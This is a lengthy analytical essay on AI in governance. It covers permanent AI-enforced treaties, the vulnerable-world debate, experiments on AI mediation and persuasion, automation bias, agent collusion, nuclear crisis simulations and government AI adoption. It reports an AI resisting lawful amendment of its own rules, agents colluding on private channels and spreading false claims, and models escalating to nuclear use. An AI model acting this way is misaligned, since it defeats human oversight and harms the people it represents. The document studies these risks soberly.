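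Imagine that an engineered virus kills a million people and twelve governments agree to license all DNA synthesis for two years. Their inspectors can't check millions of orders a day, so the governments give the job to AI, along with the power to close laboratories. The system works, and they renew the agreement. Some laboratories then find ways around the rules, so the governments instruct the AI to block any attempt to weaken enforcement.

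Ten years later, researchers discover that the rules block a valuable kind of vaccine. By then, few officials understand the system, and the AI treats a proposal to relax the rules as an attempt to weaken enforcement, so the governments may be unable to amend the agreement. Or they may be able to amend it but unwilling, because all twelve would have to consent, the licences protect drug companies in three of the countries, and no minister wants to be blamed for the next outbreak.

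The critical mistake was an instruction that covered lawful amendment as well as evasion. The governments could have told the AI to accept a vote by their legislatures, or put an expiry date on its powers as well as on the agreement. An AI that could defy twelve governments would have to be far more capable than one that checks DNA orders. The version in which governments are merely unwilling needs no such AI, so it could happen sooner. It would also be easier to reverse, because a new government or a bad enough vaccine shortage could change their minds.

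### When the world may need strong institutions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. Governments would have to stop them beforehand, and removing the controls they used to do so could also be a disaster.

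Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people and states have many different motives, and a few are willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

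Even strong policing wouldn't be enough if a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever state attacked first. The danger would then come from governments themselves, and only effective global governance could remove it. For an easily made bomb, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with AI analysing the recordings and alerting officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. One human-level AI per person would have cost about 600 times as much in 2022. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and at those rates it would take between 11 and 36 years to reach his price.

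Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and using it only in an emergency, because treaties can take decades and the system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days. He recognises that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent parties before the system could operate.

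He treats the hypothesis as an open question and gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. His argument favours only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, and a government can have that power without controlling everything else. Finnveden and colleagues note that permanent institutions might also protect human rights and preserve liberal democracy, and that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values.

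Caplan is much more afraid of world government as a remedy. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1 percent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and 25 percent if it falls to one. Separate countries have to treat people fairly well to keep them and their money, and each can learn from the others' policies. On Econlib (2008), he quoted his chapter's warning that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for a world government, and that unification might be the greater threat, though he also said he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

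Caplan offers his numbers to make a debate clearer, not as definitive estimates. The 25 percent includes the case where a totalitarian state conquers every other country, so it doesn't show that voluntarily forming a world government would raise the risk that high. A federation of democracies might be safer than the figure suggests. But AI could make the 0.1 percent too low by binding two hundred formally independent countries to one permanent treaty.

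The two views are easiest to reconcile for a treaty that bans one kind of weapon and leaves everything else to its members. Citizens could still move abroad and compare governments, which preserves much of what Caplan values. This compromise wouldn't work if a future weapon were so easy to make that enforcing the ban meant watching everyone. The choice between the two views would then depend on how likely such a weapon is, which nobody can estimate well.

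### Reasons it might not last

In the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson responds to an earlier version of the case, made in MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson argues that immortality does not give a being stable values or control of the world. Cities, firms and nations can last a very long time, yet their values often change. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "consistently rots". He thinks a single AI could impose its values everywhere only if it suddenly surpassed everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Even then, he expects aliens to compete with it in about a billion years.

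The point about aliens matters little to anyone worried about the next million years. The comparison with firms and cities is more serious, because no organisation has kept its values unchanged for long. But past organisations could not restore their founders from a backup, and the resets that Finnveden and colleagues propose are meant to prevent such changes in values. MacAskill's later essay also does not depend on one AI surging ahead, since it covers treaties and a stable balance of power as well.

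MacAskill's book supports limits on competition between cultures, so that humanity has time to reflect before it makes irreversible decisions. Hanson also objects that any authority strong enough to impose those limits could itself lock in today's values, and would probably do so faster than competition would. That danger exists even if Hanson is right that a sudden takeover is unlikely.

A broader objection is that the effects of nearly everything people do fade over time. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot, and that ageing, invention and foreign rivals may all stop driving change as they have in the past. Finnveden and colleagues add that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, the world will eventually enter one. At 0.1 percent a year, this would be more likely than not within 700 years. But their argument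 assumes that permanent states are possible, which is part of what the objection disputes, and it gives no reason to expect one this century.

People who accept the objection often make an exception for human extinction, but MacAskill thinks extinction is less exceptional than it seems. He gives at least even odds that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation, and roughly even odds that aliens would otherwise settle this part of space, which leaves about a one-in-four chance that it would stay empty. Preventing extinction would therefore mostly affect who lives here. If the replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction would still be valuable, but perhaps 75 percent less so than if this part of space were otherwise certain to stay empty. An AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who considers preventing a takeover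 valuable in the long run has to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgment while ruling out comparisons between human futures.

Learning is a harder problem for lock-in. An AI's goals may be mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in people, so new knowledge could change them without any hardware error. Voting among copies would remove random changes but not changes that affected every copy in the same way. A system might also misbehave only in situations its testers can't create. More frequent resets would reduce these dangers but leave the AI less able to cope with a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues support their proposals with arguments and analogies, not experiments on systems that learn for decades.

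Outsiders could also disrupt a locked-in institution. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would keep fighting, with natural selection determining the outcome. They might if attack is easier than defence, but if defence is much easier, each could keep its territory and values indefinitely. Even if they did fight, institutions with particular values wouldn't necessarily have an advantage if AI can fight and trade equally well for any values. Nobody knows which of these conditions would hold once technology stops advancing.

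Finally, everyone who thinks carefully enough might reach similar moral conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues accept that in this case, institutions that pursued philosophy seriously couldn't preserve many different sets of values, though institutions that refused to pursue it still could. MacAskill notes that a dictator never has to hear opposing arguments if he doesn't want to, so moral convergence would do little to correct the regimes that most need it.

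## Experiments with AI mediators, advisers and negotiators

The larger arguments depend on smaller claims that researchers can test, although they cannot test an institution meant to last a million years or let a machine run a real nuclear crisis. They have studied whether AI helps people agree, whether it can change their minds, whether people follow its advice when it is wrong, and how AI systems behave when they deal with one another. Most of the human participants were members of the public or students, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

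### Helping groups agree

The best-known test of AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding through discussion. It works like this:

1. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might speak for the whole group.
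3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A simulated vote uses the predicted rankings to pick one draft.
5. The members criticise that draft, and the system revises it.

Suppose five people disagree about closing schools during an outbreak. The second model predicts that two of them would rank closing every school first, the compromise of closing only those in affected towns second, and closing none last. It predicts that two others would rank the statements in the opposite order, and that the fifth would put the compromise first and full closure second. Only one person ranks the compromise first, but it beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, so a pairwise vote would pick it. The members haven't voted, so if the model misjudges someone, that person can object only at the criticism stage.

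The experiment took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that the system incorporated dissenting views instead of just siding with the majority. The AI's advantage was small, but even a tie would be encouraging for anyone who wants faster decisions, because software can mediate for many groups at once. The models of 2023 were also much weaker than today's, so a repeat might find a larger gap. Researchers since then seem to have debated the system's purpose more than they have tried to repeat the comparison.

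A statement that participants like may still lead to a bad decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform participants and only searches for common ground among people who are already informed. If forty officials all wrongly believe that a virus can't spread through the air, the machine may help them agree on a statement that repeats the mistake.

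Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a 2025 critique by Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for good discussion and not as its aim. Palomo Hernández adds that every choice of training data, target and voting method builds in a view of what deliberation should accomplish. In the schools example, a system that counted only first choices would have rejected the compromise.

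*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a more modest goal of finding "common ground", meaning what people accept for the sake of a conversation without necessarily believing it. A minister could therefore endorse the group's statement and later vote against the policy. Common ground in this sense can help prepare for a negotiation or a decision.

People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate. That study didn't test any AI output, so a good experience might change their minds. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with better models, participants will still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes sending AI representatives to deliberate for them. This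 would save time, but a minister who hasn't followed the discussion may not understand the result well enough to defend it.

### Changing people's minds

A mediator that interviews people in private can also persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how strong this influence can be, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

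The human persuaders had good reason to try hard because the best could win £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
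| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Two four-hour sessions with it produced no statistically clear improvement. No individual human persuader's estimated effect reliably exceeded the AI's average.

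The AI's main advantage seems to be volume. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

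In the experiments, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader. This is a serious problem for the idea of a neutral facilitator. If ten of the forty officials deciding whether to close airports favoured closure and thirty opposed it, then at those rates a facilitator secretly built to favour closure would win over about 14 opponents and create a majority. A human persuader would win over between seven and ten, producing a tie at best.

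Real officials would probably be harder to persuade. They know more about their subject than most survey participants, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0). They would also know that the facilitator was an AI, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. The example also leaves out anyone whose views would shift the other way.

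The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about a single conversation the year before an election, but much less so about a crisis in which ministers have to decide within days, before the effect wears off.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. This is some evidence that AI can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys. But participants had at most £1 at stake, so it doesn't show that AI could persuade a general to attack.

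Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. The best models may be available mainly to rich companies, campaigns and states. Even with equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. The researchers also say that cheap persuasion could instead spread influence, for example by helping a small charity compete with a well-funded rival.

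One result suggests a partial remedy, which is to limit the length and speed of an AI facilitator's messages. The facilitator would be less persuasive but could still interview forty people at once. The limit wouldn't make it neutral, and a biased facilitator would still be as persuasive as a very good human debater who speaks privately to everyone in the group.

### Following bad advice

An AI adviser can influence people who trust it even if it isn't persuasive. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that is right.

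In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) tested how people respond to advice from an AI or a human analyst. The experiment included 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden planes. After most answers, they received a recommendation from one of the two types of adviser and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

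People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. After receiving AI advice, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent probability of changing their answer, compared with 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures measure reliance more than error, because some of the advice was right. They still suggest that a short introduction to AI could make officials trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

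In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from the original survey. Across all trials, including those with correct AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, adjusted for differences such as skill at the task.

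The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. But both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. Some of these rejections may reflect confidence in their own answers rather than distrust of AI.

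Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training is why the cadets showed less automation bias than the public. Cadets learn about AI, but they differ from other young people in many other ways, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They also volunteered, in return for a little course credit. Cadets aren't serving officials either, and an officer with twenty years' experience may trust AI more or less than they do.

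The researchers measured automation bias only on the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice for themselves. This leaves out the most dangerous situation, in which people can't check the advice. A minister who reads an AI's estimate of how fast a new virus will spread usually can't check it in ten seconds, or at all.

Better AI may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. For example, if an adviser is wrong 10 percent of the time and officials catch 80 percent of its errors, 2 percent of its advice leads to a mistake. If a better model is wrong only 2 percent of the time, but officials relax and catch only 20 percent of its errors, 1.6 percent of its advice still leads to a mistake. The model's errors fall by 80 percent, but the resulting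 mistakes fall by only 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but wherever vigilance falls as accuracy rises, some of the benefit would be lost.

Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both led to deaths. In 2003, Patriot missile operators routinely relied on the system's automatic settings, and failures in its automated tracking and identification contributed to accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's computer. Requiring officials to distrust AI would therefore only replace the risk of too much trust with the risk of too little.

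### AI systems that deal with one another

If each party sends an AI delegate, people may see very little of the negotiation. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large international competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for AI negotiators. The competition was inspired by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited experts to submit strategies for a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. A contest like this can show which instructions do well against other people's, but it is less informative about treaties, because a government also has to decide what it wants.

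A delegate could also betray the people it represents by colluding with other delegates. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of AI agents a shared task, such as dividing up software jobs according to each agent's skills. In one condition, two members could also talk on a private channel. The researchers told the pair to work for the whole team and gave no hint that they should collude. They then measured collusion by calculating whether the pair did better at the others' expense, and by having another AI score the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

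The private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of the 19 models, but if increases and decreases were equally likely, at least 11 models would show an increase about a third of the time. The average increase across all the models was too small to distinguish from zero. The collusion score rose reliably, but only by about half a point. So the private channel changed how the agents talked much more clearly than it changed what they did. Even the talk may not have been collusive. In one example from this condition, an agent claimed a job that suited it and suggested that the two avoid duplicating work, as a helpful colleague would also do.

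The researchers ran one model, GPT-4.1 mini, many more times and found that it did gain an advantage. They had picked it because it stood out in the first round, which makes a lucky result more likely. They describe the finding as exploratory. A private channel also gives two agents more room to communicate, so secrecy may not be the cause of any change.

Agents told to favour themselves were more dangerous, especially in powerful positions. In a simulated hospital network, pairs of agents achieved their hidden aims more reliably when one of them controlled supplies than when both represented ordinary departments. An AI that allocates emergency vaccines might hold a similar position in government. In another test, several agents repeated the same false claim, such as that a colleague was away all week, and other agents believed it more as the number of liars grew. An institution that compares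 several AI advisers would be vulnerable to this if the advisers could read one another's answers before giving their own.

Nakamura and colleagues also warn that agents which coordinate through message boards may collude, citing METR's August 2026 investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is a reason not to be too reassured by the weak laboratory result, though it can't show how often diplomatic delegates would collude.

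In confidential mediation, rival governments would want their delegates to negotiate in private, but preventing collusion requires someone to read the messages. The two aims are compatible only if the governments trust the person or system reading the messages.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated countries. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models in both studies are now well out of date.

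*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games that lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from thirty options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and told only that model.

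At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used tactical (smaller, battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a severe but lesser step that the simulated accident turned into all-out war. These two wars are therefore better evidence that there is little room for error near the top of the escalation ladder than that a model would choose all-out war. More worrying, no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

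Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Without an announced time limit, GPT-5.2 was cautious, rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Its opponents had often learned to expect restraint. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn eleven and thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it hadn't carried out a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

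With so few games, the exact percentages mean little. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as the threatened collapse of a regime, so something else in those scenarios could explain part of the change. Even so, the change should concern anyone who wants AI advice in an emergency. A government might test an adviser for months on problems with no time limit, find it careful, and then first rely on it when a decision is due in six hours.

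The games probably exaggerate how readily a real government would escalate. Each one ended with a winner, so a model that was losing on the final turn had little to gain from holding back. A real country still exists after losing a dispute, and its leader may prefer humiliation to losing several cities. Models also played only against other models, so the results can't show whether people would have escalated less under the same rules. Finally, the models gave the orders themselves, whereas in a real government an AI would more likely advise a person, who could refuse. The aircraft experiments suggest that people often reject a machine's advice, though those participants had a picture to look at, and a president might have only the machine's assessment.

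### When AI repeats what people already think

The experiments so far concern single decisions, but AI could also affect what a society believes over a longer period. AI learns people's views from its training data and repeats them, and people may take the repetition as independent confirmation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines when this loop could fix a false belief in place. It defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. This is narrower than the kind of lock-in that would settle the long-run future, but a society that can't correct its beliefs would also find it harder to correct its institutions.

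In the paper's model, a group of people and AI try to estimate some unknown quantity. They update their beliefs as evidence arrives, but they also learn from one another. The outcome depends on whether

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

is above or below 1. Here $N$ is the number of agents, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ measure how much the people and the AI trust each other. Below 1, each echo of a belief is weaker than the last, so new evidence eventually outweighs it. Above 1, the echoes grow, and the group becomes more confident without learning anything.

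The change was sudden in the simulations, which the researchers ran 15 times at each setting. When the expression equalled 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth. At 1.0 they still did, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, the group settled on a false value in every run.

A group's size matters as much as its trust. If both trust values are 0.1, a group of 101 agents is at the threshold. With 10,001 agents, trust values of 0.01 are enough to reach it. These figures may overstate the risk from an AI with hundreds of millions of users, for which they imply that lock-in is almost certain. An AI that learns from more people may give each of them less weight, so the total weight needn't rise. Real people also read newspapers, run experiments and talk to others who disagree with them, and AI companies can correct a model that repeats a known mistake.

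The paper proposes looking for the effect outside a simulation by measuring whether a group's ideas become less diverse, which researchers can do with records of chatbot use. A loss of diversity could be an early warning of lock-in, but it couldn't establish lock-in alone, because ideas also become less diverse when people learn something true, such as that the earth goes round the sun. Researchers would have to show that the group had converged on something false or arbitrary, that AI had caused the change, and that better evidence no longer reversed it.

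A smaller version of the loop could develop within days. Suppose forty officials each ask the same AI adviser about an outbreak, repeat its answer in their private interviews, and then read a summary reporting that nearly everyone agrees. The summary would appear to reflect forty separate judgments, although they all came from the adviser. The facilitator could reduce the problem by asking officials for their views before they consult the adviser and recording where each view came from.

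### Which claims have experimental support

The best-supported claim about the benefits is that AI can draft statements that groups like at least as much as those of human mediators. This makes the facilitator the most credible of Forethought's designs, but only for finding wording that people can accept. None of these experiments compared how quickly a government acted with and without such tools, so the hope that AI would help institutions keep up with fast-moving risks remains largely untested. They also did not test confidential monitoring or automated arbitration. The negotiation competition could help designers write better instructions for delegates, but it couldn't remove the incentive to lie that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified.

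The evidence for harm varies more. It is strongest for AI's power to persuade, which large experiments have tested against skilled, well-paid human opponents. People sometimes follow bad advice from AI, though less often than they reject good advice. The crisis games are a reason to test AI advisers under deadlines, but there were too few to show how an adviser would behave in a real emergency. In laboratory studies of collusion among ordinary agents, the evidence of suspicious talk is much stronger than the evidence of harmful action. The belief loop is still mainly a theory supported by simulations. Nobody has tested whether AI would help a president seize power or make a regime permanent, and no ethical experiment could do so directly.

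Harms such as persuasion are easier to measure than benefits such as a prevented war, so counting the results on each side doesn't show that the harms are larger. A researcher can detect persuasion in 14 minutes with online volunteers. Showing that AI helped two governments reach an agreement in time to prevent a war would require many similar crises and a comparison group of governments without AI.

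## Governments that already use AI

Many governments already use AI for everyday tasks such as sorting letters, auditing taxes and paying benefits. No government has run a controlled trial of AI in a crisis, but records of this everyday use show how the systems perform when staff are busy and mistakes affect real people.

### The US inventory

US federal agencies have to report their AI "use cases", the specific tasks they use AI for or plan to. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 of them (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026), up from 710 in 2023 (Brookings, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, 2026).

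The growth since 2024 is either 105 percent or 69 percent, depending on which 2024 count is used. GovExec compares the new total with 1,757 use cases, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives about 2,133 for the same year, which matches the 69 percent Brookings reports. Some of the increase comes from clearer reporting instructions, though agencies still interpret them differently, and a few listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found a similar trend at a smaller group of 11 agencies, where use cases rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

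Most of the growth is in large agencies:

| Agency size | Average use cases in 2024 | Average use cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large (at least 15,000 employees) | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000) | 4 | 5 |

Five agencies, led by the Department of Health and Human Services, account for more than half of the total. Agencies differ partly because of the work they do, since a health department has more records to process than a small commission. But the health department's 447 projects would be little help to a small agency that had to oversee a dangerous technology.

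The federal government is using much more AI than it did, and its small agencies are falling further behind its large ones, but these figures don't show whether government is catching up with private firms, which Vaintrob doubted it would. They count projects, not the share of work that AI does, and firms publish no equivalent list. Only 1,818 of the use cases had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The supply of expertise has also shrunk. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings that asked for AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time roles from the start of 2025 until its report in April 2026.

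Agencies classed 445 use cases in the inventory as "high-impact", which requires them to describe their testing, monitoring and appeals. The inventory lacked some of this information for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already in use. The safeguards may still exist, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

The label has also become narrower. Under President Biden, agencies had to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, but under President Trump a system has to be "the principal basis" for them. Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32, including tools that help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. An official who follows a ranking nearly every time may still not consider it the principal basis for a decision, so the new test could miss very influential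 systems.

Agencies also depend on outside suppliers. Contractors helped build 72 percent of the fully deployed systems whose origin is known. Anthropic's Claude appeared in the inventory 25 times, but the administration has since told agencies to stop using it because of a dispute over military uses. A health project that ran on Claude would have lost the software even though the dispute was unrelated to health.

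### Sorting public comments in Britain

The British government asks the public to comment on about 500 proposals a year. Officials or contractors then read the replies and sort them by theme, which can take months. A government team built an AI tool, Consult, to do the sorting. It drafts a list of themes from all the replies to a question, and officials edit the list. A language model then assigns each reply to one or more themes, and officials can correct its choices.

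The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, in early 2025. The consultation asked how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and drew replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations (Scottish Government, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*). Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), who work for the team that built Consult, measured its performance in *Consult Evaluation*. Six expert reviewers divided up the replies, checked the themes Consult had chosen for each and changed any they thought wrong. They made no changes to the themes for 60 percent of the replies.

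The evaluation scored each reply with a standard measure called F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, and $R$ is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. If a reply is about safety and cost and Consult finds only safety, $P$ is 1, $R$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. The average score was 0.76. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, so Consult seems to match a human reviewer only slightly less closely than another human would.

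This comparison may make Consult look better than it is, because the reviewers saw its answer before giving their own, and automation bias could have led them to agree with it. Scoring Consult against reviewers who had not seen its answers would have been a better test.

The order of the themes usually matters more for policy than the exact counts. The reviewers' corrections moved themes by about one place on average. But in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places, and in the question with the fewest themes the top two swapped.

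Consult was worst at handling reasons that weren't on its list. It used the label "Other", which marked a new reason, only 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. It also used "No Reason Given" about 1.5 times as often as they did. Some of the difference arose because the reviewers sometimes overlooked a theme that was already on the list. They later decided that an earlier, longer list had covered most of the missing reasons. In a consultation on lip fillers, losing a few reasons hardly changes the totals. But if one nurse among 2,000 respondents mentioned an unfamiliar infection, her reply would be the most important one to read, and a tool like this might label it "No Reason Given".

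The government's claims about speed come mostly from a larger exercise, a 2025 review of the water industry in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. Consult's results matched those of at least one of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time.

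Those two percentages aren't comparable, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. If agreement means choosing exactly the same themes, a third group that agreed with each of the other two 55 percent of the time would match at least one of them between 55 and 78 percent of the time. Consult still did better than that, and its F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups were higher than the 0.74 they scored against each other. Consult seems to be about as good as an expert at this kind of sorting.

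It is less clear how much time the AI saved. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that about 96 percent of the responses came through four campaigns. It considered two of these, with more than 4,000 responses between them, separately because they didn't follow its questions. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups themselves. The two hours of sorting were part of a process that lasted almost three months, from the close of the call for evidence on 23 April to the publication of the summary on 21 July.

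Nobody has published a timed comparison of Consult with people doing the same job by hand. The Scottish reviewers spent a median of 23 seconds on each reply, and one said the tool had saved "a heck of a lot of time". But agreeing on the list of themes was so demanding that the evaluation calls the process unsustainable. The government's estimate that Consult could save 75,000 working days a year is therefore a projection that assumes officials will stop checking every reply. In May 2025, the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* said officials would soon do so on major consultations.

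The Incubator for AI's tool for consultations can sort 50,000 responses in an afternoon, but its adoption has been slow. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, in a version from September 2026, says the team can't take on new consultations and plans a wider release in 2027. If the team keeps to this plan, the tool will have taken about two years to go from first live use to general use.

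### Taiwan's rules for Uber

Consult helps officials read what the public has written, but it doesn't help people with different opinions find a policy they can all accept. The best-known online attempt to help people do that is vTaiwan, which volunteer programmers set up with the Taiwanese government after the student protests of 2014.

In 2015, vTaiwan used a program called Polis to consult the public on whether and how to allow Uber. In Polis, people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which makes quarrels harder to start. The program groups people who vote alike and shows which statements win support in every group. Participants soon split into a camp that favoured Uber and one that opposed it, but most people in both wanted passengers to have insurance and drivers to have proper licences. Officials took these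 points into a public meeting with Uber, taxi companies and drivers. In 2016 the government created a new category of taxi that customers could book through an app. Uber left briefly in 2017 after the government raised its fines, then came back and worked with licensed car-hire companies.

The vTaiwan case is good evidence that online input can affect a rule, because officials used points of agreement that the voting had revealed. It is weaker evidence about speed, because the process took more than a year and there was no similar dispute without Polis to compare it with. Participants chose to take part, so they may not have represented the public. The government was free to ignore them, and it used vTaiwan less in later years. Polis relied on ordinary statistics and wrote nothing itself. A modern language model could summarise each camp's opinions or suggest compromises, which would speed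 up the process but risk slanted summaries.

### Two benefit scandals

The two worst documented failures of automated government involved much simpler technology. In both cases the software applied or supported an unfair rule, and the people it harmed spent years trying to get anyone to correct it.

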